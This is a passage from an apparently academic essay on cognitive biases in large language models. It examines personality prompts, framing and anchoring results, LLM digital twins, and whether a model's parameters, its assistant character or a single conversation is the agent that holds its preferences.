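Personality prompts are an easier way to create different respondents. He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, told four models to take on one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and act as admission officers. The researchers measured framing by comparing admission rates when the prompt asked whether to admit a student with rates when it asked whether to reject one. GPT-4o's rates differed by about 6 points with no personality, and by less than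 1 point with any of the five traits. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the difference grew from 5 points with no personality to 18 with neuroticism.

He and Liu tested anchoring by checking whether a decision about one student influenced the decision about the next. They cite research that links neuroticism to anchoring in people's financial decisions. In GPT-4o, prompting for neuroticism made almost no difference (0.10, against 0.11 with no personality), while agreeableness tripled the effect to 0.34. In the small Llama 3, neuroticism raised the effect from 0.06 to 0.84. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had models bargain over prices and found no significant correlation between personality traits and susceptibility to anchoring. A personality prompt seems to act like any other change of wording, with effects that depend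 on the model. If the prompts were creating neurotic people, neuroticism should have had roughly the same effect everywhere.

### Whether a model's biases go together

Biases might cluster within a person. Someone who is easily anchored might also be easily swayed by whether a choice is described with "saved" or "die", because both biases come from the same carelessness or trust in what others say. A similar cluster in a model would suggest that its answers come from one mind or one character.

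Separate conversations with a model can't show whether its biases are correlated. If a model answers the disease problem in 1,000 conversations and an anchoring question in another 1,000, nothing links a particular answer in the first set to one in the second. Even if an experimenter numbers the conversations and treats each number as a participant, the correlation between the two tasks will be zero apart from chance. Biases can be correlated only across units that stay the same from one task to the next, such as one long conversation, one description of a person, or one model compared with others.

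*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) comes closest to testing this with descriptions of people. The study tested digital twins, which are models' simulations of real respondents, on 16 classic effects that the respondents had shown. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11. DeepSeek V4-Flash's twins reproduced the most, but they and the twins from two older DeepSeek models did not show the framing effect, because they avoided risk equally under both wordings. On the anchoring question about the number of African countries, twins from three models usually gave the correct answer, 54. Qwen 2.5 Max's twins did so 99.95 percent of the time.

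People who judge an activity to be riskier usually judge it to be less beneficial. Zhang and Ma found the opposite among Qwen 2.5 Max's twins. The twins' answers to individual questions mostly correlated with their humans' at less than 0.30, and on about half of the tasks the correlations were no better than chance. The twins reproduced the overall profile of a person's answers much better. These results don't measure whether a twin that shows one bias tends to show others, but they give little reason to expect the twins' biases to cluster as they do in people.

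Röseler and colleagues found that how far one anchor moves a person's estimate poorly predicts how far another will. If people are this inconsistent in their response to one kind of bias, their responses to different kinds may be unrelated. Finding no relationship between different biases in a model would therefore be weak evidence that the model does not resemble one person.

Comparing whole models is more promising, because each model uses the same parameters for every test. Knipper and colleagues found that some models are much more biased than others overall, which suggests a general tendency. But more detailed prompts reduced availability bias by up to 14.9 percent and increased overattribution (usually, explaining people's behavior by their character and not their situation) by up to 8.8 percent. If both biases came from a single trait of carelessness that clearer instructions would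 correct, more detailed prompts should have reduced both.

### Who would have the preference

If a model has preferences, they may belong to its parameters. Goldstein calls the agent at this level "the agent of the model", and his proof about betting losses concerns that agent. The parameters persist across conversations, and GPT-5.4's choices between lives show that they can consistently produce the same answer to the same question. If the parameters are the agent, the framing effect is fully an inconsistency, because one agent gives two answers to one question. But GPT-3.5's parameters also produced both self-described liberals and self-described conservatives, and GPT-5.4's produced opposite biases about layout. A preference that belongs to the parameters would have to hold across all the characters and ways of answering they support. Broad aversions, such as a reluctance to engineer a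 virus, look like better candidates than a preference for certainty.

A second possibility is that the biases belong to the assistant character that post-training produces. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about how a system represents the world concern mainly the language model, while questions about what it is disposed to do concern mainly the chatbot that developers build on it. Most framing experiments test the chatbot, explicitly or not. A character with firm opinions would explain why many of its answers barely vary and why adding demographic details changes them so little. The framing effect is evidence against this character having a preference between the two programs, because switching between "saved" and "die" doesn't prompt the model to play someone else. If role play is a form of imitation, the same result only shows what the character is like.

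If each conversation is a separate agent, as Goldstein allows with "the agent of the context", the usual tests never show that any agent is inconsistent. A conversation that chose the sure program and another that chose the gamble would be like two students who read different versions of the problem and answered once each. But an agent that exists for a single question has no time to pursue one result as circumstances change, which the minimal definition of a goal requires. The agent also has no preference before the prompt, because the wording helps create the agent.

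The simulated crowd is the weakest candidate. Ordinary models' answers vary too little to resemble a crowd's, and the models whose answers vary enough do so because their developers fitted them to published statistics. Even a perfectly simulated crowd would have no collective goals. The students in the 1981 study each had goals, but a simulated student gives only one answer, which is too little to infer a goal from.

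In long tasks, the conversation becomes a more plausible candidate for the agent that has the biases. A coding agent that works for hours in one session keeps its plans and earlier decisions in view, and can try several routes to the same result. A framing test for such an agent would put both wordings in the same session, hours apart. For example, an agent managing vaccine supplies might read one district's report in terms of survivors and later read an equivalent report from another district in terms of deaths. If it treats the districts differently, the inconsistency belongs to one agent on all of these views except the one that treats the model as a crowd. Whether it corrects the difference once it compares the two reports would show which outcome it was working toward.
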